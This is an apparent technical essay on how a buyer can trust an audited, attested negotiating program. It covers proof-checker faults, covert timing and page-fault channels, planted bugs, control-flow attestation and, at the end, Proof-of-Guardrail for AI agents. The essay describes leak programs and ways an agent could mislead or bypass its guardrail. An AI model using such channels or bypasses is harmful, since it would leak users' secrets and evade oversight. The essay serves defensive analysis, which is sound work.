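Comparator's sandbox would not have stopped the Collatz proof. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), the kernel fault survived the export. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) records that a different kernel fault, which Patrick Hulin had found with GPT-5.6 Sol, did not affect comparator.

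### An author who aims at two checkers

Suppose that each of two checkers wrongly accepts one in 1,000 of the false proofs that people write by accident. If their errors are independent, both accept the same false proof with probability

$$p_1 p_2 = \frac{1}{1{,}000} \times \frac{1}{1{,}000} = \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}.$$

This calculation doesn't apply to an author who knows a fault in each. Let $F_1$ and $F_2$ be the sets of false proofs that the two checkers accept. The author needs only one proof in $F_1 \cap F_2$, and can use it every time, however rare such proofs are. The cost of finding it is roughly

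$$c_1 + c_2 + c_{\text{join}},$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the costs of finding the two faults and $c_{\text{join}}$ is the cost of fitting them into one proof. If each fault costs £5,000 to find and joining them costs little, the vendor breaks even after about ten £1,000 deals instead of five. The extra checker has doubled the vendor's costs, whereas it made accidental errors a thousand times rarer. In the Collatz case joining may have been fairly easy, because the official kernel ignored whatever stood in the unchecked place.

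A second checker gives much better protection if the proof's author can't find a usable fault in it. In August, Lean's developers fixed three more routes to a proof of "False", which Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had reported using the company's internal models. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) notes that all three need deliberately constructed input, so they threaten people who check strangers' proofs but not those who check only their own. Nanoda, used as a second checker, would have stopped two of the three.

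| Fault in official Lean | Effect on nanoda |
|---|---|
| Skipped arguments (July) | Fault absent, but an older version accepted Kumar's proof through another fault |
| Answers to equality questions depended on earlier questions | Caught both known exploits |
| A faulty test of whether something is a proposition | Accepted the false proof |
| An overflowing memory counter | Unaffected |

The same error in the proposition test let a false proof past both checkers, although different people had written them in different languages. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) adds that a third checker, lean4lean, probably didn't have this error. But lean4lean did have the July fault, because its developers had ported that part from the official kernel. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* describes it as "not really an independent implementation" for this reason.

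Checkers written in several languages remain valuable when the author wants a valid proof. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann Hypothesis with the aid of Claude, in a Lean proof of about 17 million lines that nobody could read in full. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a bug in one version of the kernel is unlikely to be in another. However, a buyer facing a dishonest vendor also has to consider proofs that exploit a different bug in each version.

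According to Lean's *Comparator*, adding nanoda means the user only has to assume that at least one of Lean's kernel and nanoda is correct, instead of relying on Lean's kernel alone. In July, even this weaker assumption failed because both the official kernel and the older nanoda were incorrect.

The buyer can make it harder for the vendor to tailor a false proof to a checker's bugs. Imamura's audit certificate contains a digest of the proof, so the vendor can't swap in a different proof later without being noticed. The buyer could then choose another checker, perhaps one released after the audit, and ask the vendor to have it check the same proof inside a TEE. The vendor can prepare for every checker that is already public, but not for one that doesn't exist yet. Lean Kernel Arena is of some help in choosing a checker, since it ranks them first by how few invalid proofs they accept.

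### Smaller kernels, stricter statements and faster fixes

Most proof checkers keep the kernel small so that people can inspect it. *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), a polemic against automated proof, argues that the Lean bugs discredit this approach and that checkers merely move the problem of trust into complicated software. The trust does move, but a buyer gains a lot by having to trust one program that thousands of people use and attack, instead of a private program from each vendor. The paper is wrong to argue that users must also trust the language model's reasoning, because a sound kernel rejects a bad proof regardless of its source.

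Researchers can also prove the kernel correct. *Lean4Lean* (2024) reports proofs for parts of a Lean kernel, and the work exposed one soundness bug. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) explains why such proofs can't remove all need for trust. Suppose a theory $T$ proves that a program is safe, but some run of the program violates the property. $T$ can confirm the violation by calculation, so $T$ proves both that the program is safe and that it isn't. Anyone who relies on the proof is therefore assuming that $T$ is consistent, and a consistent theory with enough arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. Inconsistency is a much smaller concern than software faults. De Moura describes the July fault as an error in the implementation, not in Lean's logic.

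Restricting the axioms that a proof may use takes little effort and blocks an easy way to get a false proof accepted. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) points out that if the environment already contains a statement as an axiom, anyone can "prove" the statement by citing it. Comparator accepts only the axioms that its user lists, usually the three standard ones.

Comparator also compares statements. The buyer writes the property in her own file, with every definition it uses, and comparator confirms that the vendor has proved exactly that property. This prevents the vendor from defining `verified` so that no seller ever qualifies. But the buyer has to leave a blank for the vendor's private program, and Lean's documentation warns that people can abuse blanks. In its example, a solver is supposed to fill a blank with "true" or "false" and prove that the answer is equivalent to the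 Riemann Hypothesis, but can instead fill in the hypothesis itself and prove the equivalence trivially. The documentation therefore requires a further check of what fills the blank, possibly by a person. Comparator can't check whether the buyer's blank contains a program that would bargain well, or whether the vendor will run that program. Imamura's matching source digests can show whether the vendor will run it, provided that the auditor derives the program in the proof from the source.

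Lean's developers pushed a fix for the July fault an hour after Gopinathan reported it, and released a corrected version the same day. They then searched for related faults. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists several more, including one that could affect comparator users who didn't also run a checker such as nanoda. Fast fixes reduce the number of deals in which a vendor can use a false proof, but only if buyers stop accepting certificates from the faulty version. Brossard recommends checking existing proofs again with the corrected kernel. An attested audit makes this practical, because the certificate identifies the auditor that issued it. The buyer can reject every certificate from an auditor with a known fault and ask for a new one. An honest vendor needs only some computing time to produce it, while a dishonest vendor has to find another fault.

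## Leaks through timing and other channels the property does not mention

If the attested property covers only the text of the program's messages, a vendor can leak the reserve price to the seller without a faulty checker. The seller can also see when each message arrives, how long it is and how many there are. The program can encode the price in any of these, even when a sound proof shows that the price never changes a word of an offer.

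### The confinement problem

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how a customer who gives private data to a service written by someone else can stop it from passing the data to the service's owner. He noted that wrong answers give the customer evidence for a complaint, whereas a leak usually leaves no sign. The van's buyer likewise can't tell from the £10,000 price whether there was a leak, because unsuccessful bargaining could just as well have led to it.

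Some of the routes on Lampson's list are obvious. The service can remember the data until its owner calls it, write the data to the owner's file or send the owner a message. It can also encode the data in the bill, which the owner has to see. If the operating system stops anyone from writing to a file while a program is reading it, the service can open a file or leave it closed, and the owner learns one bit by trying to write to it. The service can also alternate between heavy computing and heavy disk use, and a program on the same machine can detect the changes in speed.

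The operating system works as designed in the last two cases. *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* describes covert channels as typically side effects of trusted software working properly. Proving the operating system correct therefore doesn't rule out covert channels unless the definition of correctness excludes them.

Lampson's strictest remedy was total isolation, in which the service may not call any other program. He considered this impractical, and a negotiator that can't contact the seller is useless. His alternative, masking, lets the customer decide everything the service sends through such channels. The customer would fix the bill in advance, as companies do with purchase orders, and the operating system would hold the service to a fixed pattern of activity, slowing it down if necessary.

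### Accidental and deliberate senders

*Time Protection* (Ge, Yarom and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes side channels from covert channels by whether the sender cooperates. In a side channel, the victim leaks information unwittingly during its normal work, and the attacker has to pick the signal out of the noise. In a covert channel, the sender chooses a clear signal and times it to suit the receiver. The paper notes that the same mechanism generally carries far less information as a side channel than as a covert channel, often by orders of magnitude. An audit that measures how much an honest program leaks by accident can therefore greatly underestimate how much a hostile program could send.

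The distinction also affects what a TEE can do for the buyer. Hunt, Zhu and colleagues (2016) explain in *Ryoan* that enclaves (single-process TEEs such as SGX) are designed for a program that its user trusts, running on a machine that she doesn't. The hardware doesn't stop the program from signalling to the operating system. In the van example, the vendor supplies the program and owns the machine, so it controls both ends of the channel.

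### How much a delay can carry

Suppose the buyer now requires the text of every counter-offer to depend only on the van's estimated value and the seller's messages. The vendor can satisfy this with the following program, in which `i` is the number of the reply:

```
counter_offer(seller, estimate, reserve, i)
    ensures: the text depends only on estimate and the seller's messages
    if bit i of reserve is 1: wait 15 ms
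    else: wait 5 ms
    send(seller, next_offer(estimate))
```

If the seller also uses a program, the two can exchange about 100 messages a second. Any whole number of pounds up to £10,000 fits into 14 bits, because $2^{14} = 16{,}384$. At one bit per reply, the seller learns the reserve price after 14 replies, or about 0.14 seconds. Leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take about 2.56 seconds.

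Network delays will make the seller misread some of the bits. If each bit flips independently with probability $p$, information theory gives the most that one reply can carry:

$$C = 1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

With a tenth of the bits flipped, $C$ is 0.531 bits per reply. Leaking the key then takes at least $256/0.531 \approx 482$ replies, or about 4.8 seconds.

| Share of bits that flip | Capacity (bits per reply) | Ideal time for the price | Ideal time for the key |
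|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0.14 s | 2.56 s |
| 10% | 0.531 | 0.26 s | 4.8 s |
| 40% | 0.029 | 4.8 s | 88 s |
| 50% | 0 | never | never |

These times assume ideal error-correcting codes, which work best on long messages, but a crude method also works well for a message as short as a price. At a 10% error rate, if the program sends each bit five times and the seller takes the majority, sending the price takes 0.7 seconds and the seller gets all 14 bits right 89% of the time.

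The buyer could have the machine add random delays, but Lampson had already observed that a suitable code gets the information through any nonzero signal, however faint. The delays would only slow the leak, though that can still be useful in a negotiation with few messages. At a 40% error rate, leaking the price takes about 480 replies.

Message length can leak information in the same way. If the program can pad a message to any of 16 lengths, each message carries four bits, and four messages are enough to leak the price. The program can also leak another bit by choosing whether to send an offer as one message or two.

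### Noninterference

The requirement that the buyer's secret have no effect on what the seller sees is called noninterference. For a deterministic program $P$, write $\ell$ for the public inputs, including the seller's messages, and $h$ for the secret. Let $\mathrm{obs}$ be everything the seller can observe. Then $P$ satisfies noninterference if

$$\forall \ell, h, h':\;\; \mathrm{obs}(P,\ell,h) = \mathrm{obs}(P,\ell,h').$$

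In words, if only the buyer's reserve price changed, the seller would notice no difference. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, credit the idea to Goguen and Meseguer. In their version, deleting the commands of people with high security clearance must not change anything that people with low clearance see.

The definition of noninterference compares two runs, and no condition on single runs can replace it. Suppose the secret is one bit and there are three programs. The first always waits 5 ms and the second always waits 15 ms, so both satisfy noninterference. The third leaks the secret by waiting 5 ms if it is 0 and 15 ms if it is 1. Any condition on single runs that the first two programs satisfy must allow the first program's run with secret 0 and the second program's run with secret 1. These are the only two runs of the third program, so it satisfies the condition too.

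The properties that Alpern and Schneider divided into safety and liveness are sets of permitted runs, so they cannot express noninterference. Clarkson and Schneider therefore define a hyperproperty as a set of permitted systems, where each system is a set of runs. If $T$ is the set of all runs of a program, the program has the property $P$ when $T \subseteq P$, but it has the hyperproperty $\mathbf{H}$ when $T \in \mathbf{H}$. A limit on average response time over all runs is another hyperproperty, because whether one slow reply is acceptable depends on how fast the others are.

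Many checking tools can't express such a requirement. *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2014) points out that the standard logics for describing behaviour over time refer to one run at a time, and proposes two new logics that can refer to several. An auditor can also use an ordinary tool with a method called self-composition, which joins the program to a copy of itself with all the variables renamed. Both copies get the same public inputs but possibly different secrets, and the tool has to prove that their public outputs always match. An ordinary tool can express this requirement because it is about single runs of the combined program. Clarkson and Schneider prove that self-composition with $k$ copies works for any hyperproperty whose violations show up in a fixed number $k$ of partial runs.

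Full noninterference would exclude every program that can bargain, so the buyer can instead require that the timing and length of messages reveal nothing beyond what their text already reveals. If two runs have the same public inputs and the same text so far, their messages must also have the same lengths and arrival times. An honest program can meet this requirement, and the program that waits 5 or 15 ms fails it. The requirement compares only two runs at a time, so self-composition can check it.

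### Choices that the design leaves open

Programmers often prove something about a design and then refine it, which means writing code that fills in the details and does only what the design permits. Removing some of the permitted runs can't introduce a forbidden one, so refinement preserves every property of single runs, but it can destroy noninterference.

Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. The possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is, so the system satisfies the policy that the possible outputs don't depend on the secret. One refinement always outputs the secret bit, which reveals the secret completely even though each of the refinement's runs was possible in the original system.

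The vendor could use the same trick by having an auditor certify a design in which the program "waits either 5 or 15 ms", then writing code that chooses the delay according to the reserve price. To prevent this, the buyer can insist on a proof about the final code or demand a stricter policy that survives refinement. Clarkson and Schneider show that a policy survives if every violation can be demonstrated by a finite number of partial runs. One such policy is observational determinism, which requires everything the observer sees to be the same whenever the starting conditions look the same. The design itself would fail this policy, provided the observer in the definition can see delays.

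### Observers who see more than the model includes

The proof depends on what the definition of $\mathrm{obs}$ includes. A widely used version of observational determinism, by Zdancewic and Myers, ignores repeated states and treats two runs as equivalent if one merely stops earlier. A waiting program repeats its current state, so short and long waits count as the same behaviour. The vendor's program could satisfy this definition and still send the reserve price through its delays.

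For any definition, the auditor proves

$$\mathrm{obs}_{\text{model}}(P,\ell,h) = \mathrm{obs}_{\text{model}}(P,\ell,h'),$$

but the buyer needs the same equation for $\mathrm{obs}_{\text{real}}$, which covers everything that an observer of the actual machine can detect. Two well-known attacks exploit the difference.

#### Spectre and constant-time code

Cryptographers protect secret keys from timing attacks by writing constant-time code, in which neither the choice of instructions nor the memory addresses they use depend on the key. A proof of this compares two runs with different keys and shows that an observer who sees every instruction and address can't tell them apart. Early proofs assumed sequential execution, in which the processor executes only the instructions the program calls for, in order.

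Real processors predict which way a program will branch and start running the next instructions before the branch condition has been computed. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but the discarded work has already changed the contents of its cache, a small store of recently used data. In Spectre, an attack disclosed in 2018, the attacker causes a wrong prediction so that the processor briefly skips a check and uses a secret value as a memory address. The attacker then times memory accesses to find out which address it was. Those instructions never run in the sequential model, so a proof in that model remains valid even though the program leaks the key.

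Spectre also has features of both side and covert channels. Ge and colleagues describe it as a covert channel whose sender the attacker assembles from pieces of the victim's own code. So an honest programmer can supply a sender without knowing it.

The remedy is for the proof to also compare runs in which the processor guesses wrong. But the new proof holds only if the model includes every kind of guess the processor makes and every trace it leaves, and chip makers don't document all of this. Ge and colleagues found leaks on an Intel processor that they attributed to its prefetchers, circuits that fetch data and instructions before the program asks for them. They could switch off the data prefetcher but not the instruction prefetcher.

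#### Page faults in enclaves

SGX encrypts a program's memory but leaves the operating system to manage it, in blocks of 4 kilobytes called pages. The operating system can mark a page as unavailable. When the program next touches that page, the processor reports a page fault that identifies the page to the operating system. By doing this repeatedly, the operating system can record which pages the program used, in order. Xu and colleagues showed in 2015 how much this record can reveal. According to Hunt and colleagues, such attacks have recovered document text and images from programs that were not written to leak them.

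A program designed to leak can reveal a secret with a single page fault. The vendor's negotiator could set aside 10,000 pages of memory, about 41 megabytes, and access only the page whose number equals the reserve price. The fault would reveal the whole price to the vendor's operating system, and the vendor could pass it to the seller. The program would have sent nothing to anyone, the measurement and signature would still be valid, and the encryption would be intact.

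Hunt and colleagues thought the channel would disappear if enclaves handled their own page faults, and hoped that chip makers would make this change. They left page faults, caches and other hardware channels out of their own threat model. Imamura's design leaves them out too, so a buyer who relies on an attested audit has to assume that the vendor's operating system can receive anything the program signals through them.

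### Fixed sizes and fixed times

Hunt and colleagues' system, Ryoan, runs the vendor's program in a sandbox inside an SGX enclave. The buyer has to trust the sandbox, whose measurement she can check, but not the program. The sandbox reads the whole input before the program starts, and from then on the program can't call the operating system. When the program finishes, the sandbox pads or cuts the output using a preset formula that depends only on the input's length, then wipes the program's memory. This is close to Lampson's masking, and it removes the leak through message length without requiring a proof about the program.

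Programs running under Ryoan took longer than on ordinary Linux, by 27% for image recognition, 48% for email filtering, 91% for translation and 419% for health analysis. The slowdown was greatest for health analysis because each request needed very little computing, so the fixed overhead was large by comparison. Hunt and colleagues measured these times on a laptop and had to simulate some hardware features that weren't yet on sale.

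They proposed but did not build the corresponding defence for time, which would make every request take a fixed period, with the sandbox waiting idly if the program finishes early. This adds long delays when running times vary widely, since every request then takes as long as the slowest. The delay should matter little for a negotiator, because a seller hardly cares whether an offer takes 5 ms or 50. The sandbox would also have to send a filler message of the usual length whenever the program missed its deadline, or the program could signal by being late. Even then, the sandbox can't fully control its own timing, because the vendor's operating system schedules it.

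Ryoan also suits single requests better than negotiations. It lets the program process each input only once and keep no memory of it, which limits what the program can leak. Hunt and colleagues warn that this limit fails if the program can use random numbers and the user submits the same data repeatedly. The program can then leak a randomly chosen bit each time, until the receiver has them all. A negotiation is even easier to exploit, because the same reserve price is an input to every reply and the seller can indicate in each message which bit to send next.

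### Keeping programs on one machine apart

A dishonest program can also signal to another program on the same computer. Both use the same caches, so each can slow the other down. Ge and colleagues demonstrated this on seL4, a small operating system kernel whose machine-checked proofs of confidentiality do not cover timing. One program made different system calls to represent different symbols, and another read the symbols by timing its own memory accesses. The channel carried 395 bits a second, enough to send the reserve price in about 35 ms.

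A modified version of the seL4 kernel provides a feature called time protection, which prevents one program's activity from affecting another's speed. It gives each group of programs its own part of the larger caches and its own copy of the kernel, and it clears the smaller caches whenever it switches between groups. Clearing takes longer if a program has changed more data, which created a new channel of 1.4 bits per switch on an Arm processor. The kernel therefore also waits until a fixed time has passed. It prevents one group's interrupts from arriving during another group's turn.

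| Channel | Leak without the defence | Leak with it |
|---|---|---|
| Intel, first-level data cache | 4,000 | 0.6 |
| Intel, second-level cache | 2,700 | 50.5 |
| Intel, shared kernel | 790 | 0.6 |
| Intel, timer interrupts | 902 | 0.5 |
| Arm, time taken to clear caches | 1,400 | 16.3 |

The figures are thousandths of a bit per attempt. With the defence, only the second-level cache still showed a definite leak. The others were either consistent with zero or below one thousandth of a bit, the smallest leak the measurements could reliably detect. At 50.5 thousandths, sending the reserve price would take at least 277 attempts. Ge and colleagues used simple signals because they wanted to show whether a channel existed, so a determined author might send more through the remaining one. They also acknowledge that sampled measurements can never prove there is no leak.

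Programs with half the cache ran 3.4% slower on average on the Intel processor and 1.1% slower on the Arm one, with worst cases of 11% and 7%. These slowdowns are much smaller than Lipner expected in 1975. According to lecture notes from Purdue University, he suggested giving each program a virtual clock that depends only on its own activity, but concluded that closing covert channels would slow programs unreasonably. He also saw that users can tell time from outside the system. This objection still holds because the seller has a clock, so time protection does not prevent leaks through delayed replies.

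Time protection also can't stop two programs running simultaneously on different processor cores from signalling through the connections between the cores, because current hardware can't partition those connections. To confine a hostile program, the kernel must therefore run only one group at a time. Time protection helps only if the buyer can trust the kernel, but on the vendor's machine the operating system outside the TEE is one of the things she wants to keep out.

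#### The unfinished proof

Ge and colleagues tested time protection but did not prove that it works. In *Where are we with Time Protection?*, Sison (2026) reported in September on the work to prove it. The team first planned to record every memory address the kernel touches, but this broke existing seL4 proofs in more than 685 places, not counting those already repaired. The team switched to a simpler condition and is still proving it for the abstract model of the kernel, then has to extend the result to the C code.

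The result will also depend on the hardware. Sison writes in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (2026) that the proof relies entirely on a new contract between hardware and software.

Isolating a program is simpler than controlling what it communicates, but a negotiator needs to communicate. Suppose one program may send data to another but may receive nothing back. If they share memory, the receiver can signal to the sender just by reading, because reading changes what is in the cache and the sender can time the difference. Sison reports that copying the data between separate areas of memory closes this channel but adds about 19–34% overhead per page. A method with less overhead, which tries to clear the cache by loading other data into it, still leaked when the shared area was large. Nobody can feasibly verify that method without knowing how the processor chooses which data to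 discard. The team has therefore moved to an experimental processor design that can divide its largest cache and clear each part separately.

### Accepting a limited leak

Lampson suggested a cheaper option for customers who can tolerate some leakage, which is to put an upper limit on it. Ryoan's designers propose this for time. If the sandbox releases each result after one of $k$ fixed periods, and the program handles $N$ requests, the delays can carry at most

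$$N \log_2 k \text{ bits}.$$

With eight possible periods, the delays can leak at most three bits per request. This limit is easier to justify than a claim of zero leakage, because the auditor only has to show that the sandbox enforces the schedule whatever the program does. The limit covers only the delays, so the page-fault channel needs a separate one.

How much three bits matter depends on the secret. Someone who learns three bits of a 256-bit key still has $2^{253}$ possibilities to try. But if the seller already knows the reserve price is between £8,000 and £12,000, three bits narrow it to a £500 range, and the buyer loses most of their room to bargain.

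How long a leak lasts also matters. Ge and colleagues call leaks below a thousandth of a bit per attempt negligible, but at 100 attempts a second such a channel could carry up to a tenth of a bit per second, or a 256-bit key in about 43 minutes. They note that even a low rate is a concern when the secret is small and long-lived, like a web server's key. The key's owner can replace it before too much leaks, but the buyer can't keep changing what she is willing to pay, so she has to limit the number of replies. With two possible delays per reply and at most ten replies, the program can leak ten bits, enough to narrow 10,000 possible prices to about ten.

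## Harmful behaviour supplied after the check

A limit of ten bits protects the buyer only while the program that deals with the seller behaves like the one the auditor examined. The auditor can examine only what exists at the time of the audit, so the vendor can have a harmless program certified and supply the harmful part later, as a message that exploits a flaw in the program, a file of instructions for the program, or new code that replaces it. The certificate remains genuine, and its statements about the examined code remain true.

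### Flaws planted for later use

Attackers usually have to find a flaw in somebody else's program. A dishonest developer can put a flaw in their own program, get the program approved and then exploit the flaw.

In 2013, Apple reviewed every app before admitting it to the App Store, and iPhones ran only code that Apple had signed. *Jekyll on iOS* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2013) showed that a developer could pass this review and still decide afterwards what the app would do. The paper illustrates the idea with a greeting-card app that downloads cards from the developer's server, reads the user's address book to send them to friends, and reports failures to the server. The address book never goes into a failure report, so an analysis that looks for a route from the address book to the developer finds none.

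The app's download function contains a memory fault. Once the app is on someone's phone, the server can send a card that triggers the fault. The app then jumps straight from reading the address book to sending the report, with the address book as its contents. The attack changes only the order in which the app runs instructions that Apple has signed.

Testing every path through the app would not have revealed the theft. Reviewers often represent a program by its control-flow graph, in which each node is a block of instructions and each edge is a jump from one block to another. Let $E$ be the edges in the graph that the reviewer sees, and $E_{\text{run}}$ the jumps that can happen on a user's phone. Full path coverage means following every path made of edges in $E$. The theft needs an edge in

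$$E_{\text{run}} \setminus E,$$

which appears only when someone triggers the fault.

Wang and colleagues tested the idea by modifying an open-source news reader, which Apple approved after seven days. They installed it on their own test devices and withdrew it at once. According to Apple's figures, nobody else downloaded it. On the test devices, the app could post tweets, record video and dial numbers without the user's knowledge. It could also send email and text messages on iOS 5, but not on iOS 6, where Apple had moved the final confirmation into a separate process.

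A single approval is weak evidence about reviewing in general, since Apple's reviewers had only the compiled app and Apple kept most of its methods secret. The argument about missing edges is stronger, because it applies to any audit that takes the control-flow graph as given. An auditor with the full source code could still certify the greeting-card app if its tool traced data flow only along $E$. The van's vendor could write the negotiator in the same way, with a fault that only its friend's offers would trigger.

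#### Extra steps that a proof permits

Proofs can have a similar gap. Vanegue (2014) points out in *The Weird Machines in Proof-Carrying Code* that the original version of proof-carrying code checks conditions at particular points in the program, which doesn't rule out other behaviour between those points.

Write $SP(\Pi, \mathit{Inv}, \mathit{Post})$ for the statement that the program $\Pi$ meets the conditions $\mathit{Inv}$ at the chosen points and $\mathit{Post}$ at the end. What Vanegue calls proof aliasing is the existence of another program for which the same statement holds:

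$$\exists\, \Pi' \neq \Pi:\;\; SP(\Pi', \mathit{Inv}, \mathit{Post}).$$

$\Pi'$ can carry out extra steps as long as the expected values are in place at every checked point. Vanegue also describes an ideal version in which only one program satisfies each proof, but then two programs that behave identically would need different proofs, and even a harmless optimisation would invalidate a proof. It would also rule out property-based attestation, which depends on properties that many programs can have.

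Aliasing means that $L$, the set of programs with the attested property, has more than one member. It is dangerous only if the policy allows harmful extra steps. Vanegue recommends combining proofs with cryptographic signatures, which would stop an outsider from replacing $\Pi$ with $\Pi'$. That doesn't help the buyer, because her vendor can write $\Pi'$ and sign it.

#### What one flipped bit can do

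Vanegue's title uses security researchers' name for the unintended computer that an attacker gains when a program goes wrong, but the paper leaves a complete definition to later work. In 2017, Dullien, in *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability*, supplied a formal one. It starts from the machine that the programmer meant to build, with its intended states and the rules for moving between them. The program imitates this machine on a real computer, which has many more states:

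$$Q_{\text{cpu}} = Q_{\text{sane}} \,\cup\, Q_{\text{trans}} \,\cup\, Q_{\text{weird}}.$$

The three sets don't overlap. Sane states correspond to intended ones, transitory states occur on the way from one intended state to the next, and weird states correspond to neither. A programming error or a hardware fault can put the computer into a weird state. The program then keeps applying its rules to data they were never meant for, and each further input acts as an instruction to the weird machine. An exploit is a sequence of such instructions that breaks a security property.

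Dullien's example is a small server that stores up to 5,000 password-secret pairs and gives out a secret only in return for its password. One version keeps the pairs in a plain table, and another keeps them in linked lists, where each record contains the position of the next. Dullien lets an attacker pause the server once, flip any one bit of the stored data and then resume it.

In the linked-list version, the attacker changes one stored position so that the server reads a record at an offset of one cell. The server then treats one of the attacker's secrets as a password. While removing that record, it overwrites the victim's password with a number the attacker can predict. The attacker submits that number and receives the victim's secret.

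The table version is safe. Dullien proves that an attacker who can't flip a bit can achieve anything that one who can flip a bit can, by sending at most 10,000 extra messages. With about 4.3 billion possible passwords, that many extra guesses have roughly a 1 in 430,000 chance of finding the right one.

Both versions implement the same intended machine, so a certificate that the server meets its specification could be true of both. A vendor who expects to be able to cause a fault can choose the version that is easier to exploit. A buyer who knows this can ask for the more secure one, although Dullien proved it secure only for a tiny program and one kind of attacker.

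The table version also partly answers Bratus, Darley and colleagues (2014), who warn in *Beyond Planted Bugs in “Trusting Trust”* that people can't trust even their own code if it accepts arbitrary input from the internet. They expect a mixture of bugs and features to turn such code into a weird machine sooner or later. That may be sensible for large programs, but it isn't true of every program.

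#### Memory safety

The most direct defence against planted memory faults is to use a language that rules them out, such as Java, Go or Rust. Wang and colleagues agree that this would prevent the faults their app relied on. They are less hopeful about finding such faults in existing code, because no algorithm can find all of them in every program. The buyer can avoid the need for such an algorithm by requiring a proof of memory safety from the vendor and refusing any program that comes without one.

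Memory-safe programs still depend on a runtime that may have faults, as Lean's did. A program can also treat input as instructions without any memory fault, as when Verdi's interface layer read part of a key name as a second command. Dullien's linked lists would be vulnerable in a memory-safe language too, if the program stored them in an array and something changed a stored position to another valid one.

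#### Control-flow attestation

Another defence is to check which jumps the program makes as it runs. Ordinary attestation can't detect the greeting-card theft because the measurement is the same before and after the attack. *On the Verification of Control Flow Attestation Evidence* (2024) explains that attacks that reuse existing code don't modify it.

Ammar, Caulfield and De Oliveira Nunes (2024), in *SoK*, compare two ways to check the jumps. Control-flow integrity computes the permitted graph in advance and intervenes on the device when the program leaves it. Control-flow attestation gives a remote verifier evidence of the path that the program took:

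1. The verifier sends the device a random challenge.
2. The device carries out the requested operation while a trusted component logs the destination of each jump.
3. The trusted component signs the challenge, the log and a measurement of the program.
4. The verifier checks the signature and whether the log describes a legitimate path.

C-FLAT, the first such system, condensed the whole path into one digest. This kept the report short, but the verifier had to work out which path produced it. A program with 40 independent yes-or-no choices has $2^{40}$ possible paths, or about 1.1 trillion. Most later systems therefore send the log itself.

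A full log would expose the theft in the greeting-card app, since it would contain a jump that isn't in the graph. An attacker can also do harm by changing only data, such as the number of times a loop runs, so that every jump is legitimate. Control-flow integrity mostly doesn't detect these attacks. In Dullien's linked-list server, for example, the attacker stole the secret without making the program leave its graph. A log records the path, and some systems also record the data inputs, so a verifier who knew what to expect could notice something odd. But Ammar and colleagues found that researchers have largely overlooked how a verifier should analyse the log.

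The van's buyer has another difficulty, because a log of the negotiator's choices would expose the vendor's private strategy. She would need a trusted tool to read the log inside a TEE and give her only the result.

Most systems for control-flow attestation are designed for small devices such as sensors. *HPCCFA* (2026) applies the idea to enclaves, using counters built into the processor. It detects violations rather than preventing them, but it can stop a compromised enclave from leaking data. In earlier systems, a compromised device could withhold its log. *Boosting Device Utilization in Control Flow Auditing* (2026) describes newer designs that address this by pausing the program until the verifier has received the evidence and confirmed its trust. A pause before each offer could stop a leak from reaching the seller.

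### Input that acts as a program

The vendor doesn't need a flaw if the program is designed to take instructions. The negotiator could be a general-purpose bargaining program that reads its strategy from a private file:

```
negotiate(seller, estimate, reserve, strategy)     (measured)
    follow the rules in strategy

strategy                                           (loaded later)
    open at 80% of reserve
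```

The measurement identifies the bargaining program, which is harmless by itself. Write $f$ for the measured program, $x$ for the public input, $s$ for the private input that arrives later and $r = f(x,s)$ for the result. An audit of $f$ with one harmless file says nothing about the next file. The buyer needs the property to hold for every file the vendor might load:

$$\forall s:\; \varphi(f(\cdot,s)).$$

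#### Proof-of-Guardrail

A recent system for AI agents has this structure. Many developers run agents as online services and say that a guardrail, a program that screens an agent's responses and actions, protects the user, but users can't see whether the guardrail runs. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets a developer prove that the guardrail runs while keeping the agent private.

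The guardrail is open source, and so is a wrapper program that passes all the agent's inputs and outputs through it. The wrapper and guardrail start inside a TEE, which measures them. The developer's agent is loaded after the measurement, as the secret input $s$. For each response, the hardware signs a report containing the measurement and a digest of the user's request and the response. The user compares the measurement with one computed from the public code.

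Jin and colleagues built the system with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and simulated three kinds of tampering. The user's check detected every attempt.

| What the developer changed | What gave it away | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| A line of the guardrail's code | The measurement | 10 of 10 |
| A byte of the signed report | The signature | 100 of 100 |
| The response shown to the user | The digest | 100 of 100 |

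Running inside the TEE increased latency by 34% on average. Signing a report took about 100 milliseconds, and checking one took 5 milliseconds. Jin and colleagues consider these delays acceptable for a chatbot. The server cost about 18 times as much per hour as an ordinary one that could run the same agent, mainly because everything in the TEE has to fit in memory.

The tests show that the cryptography works, but all three changes were to things that the measurement, signature or digest covers. None affected the agent, for which the user has no reference value. Jin and colleagues warn against interpreting or advertising the proof as proof of safety. An unmeasured agent could still cause harm by misleading the guardrail or by exploiting a flaw in the wrapper to bypass it.

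The guardrails also made many mistakes even when the developer was honest. Llama Guard 3, a language model that classifies content as safe or unsafe, caught only 54% of the unsafe examples in the test. It also ran on an outside service, which the user had to trust as well because the measurement covered the code that called the service but not the model itself. In one version, which let the agent offer a proof, the digest covered the response but not the request, so the proof couldn't show which request the screened response answered.

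#### Inputs that cannot execute

Jin and colleagues suggest allowing only prompts, and no executable code, into the TEE after the measurement. This restriction would make it much harder for an agent to interfere with the wrapper. But it can't make the prompt harmless, because a language model acts on the text it reads, including instructions such as "Open at 80% of the reserve price" that contain no executable code. Dullien makes the general point that there is no mathematical distinction between program and data, since each party regards what it controls as the program.

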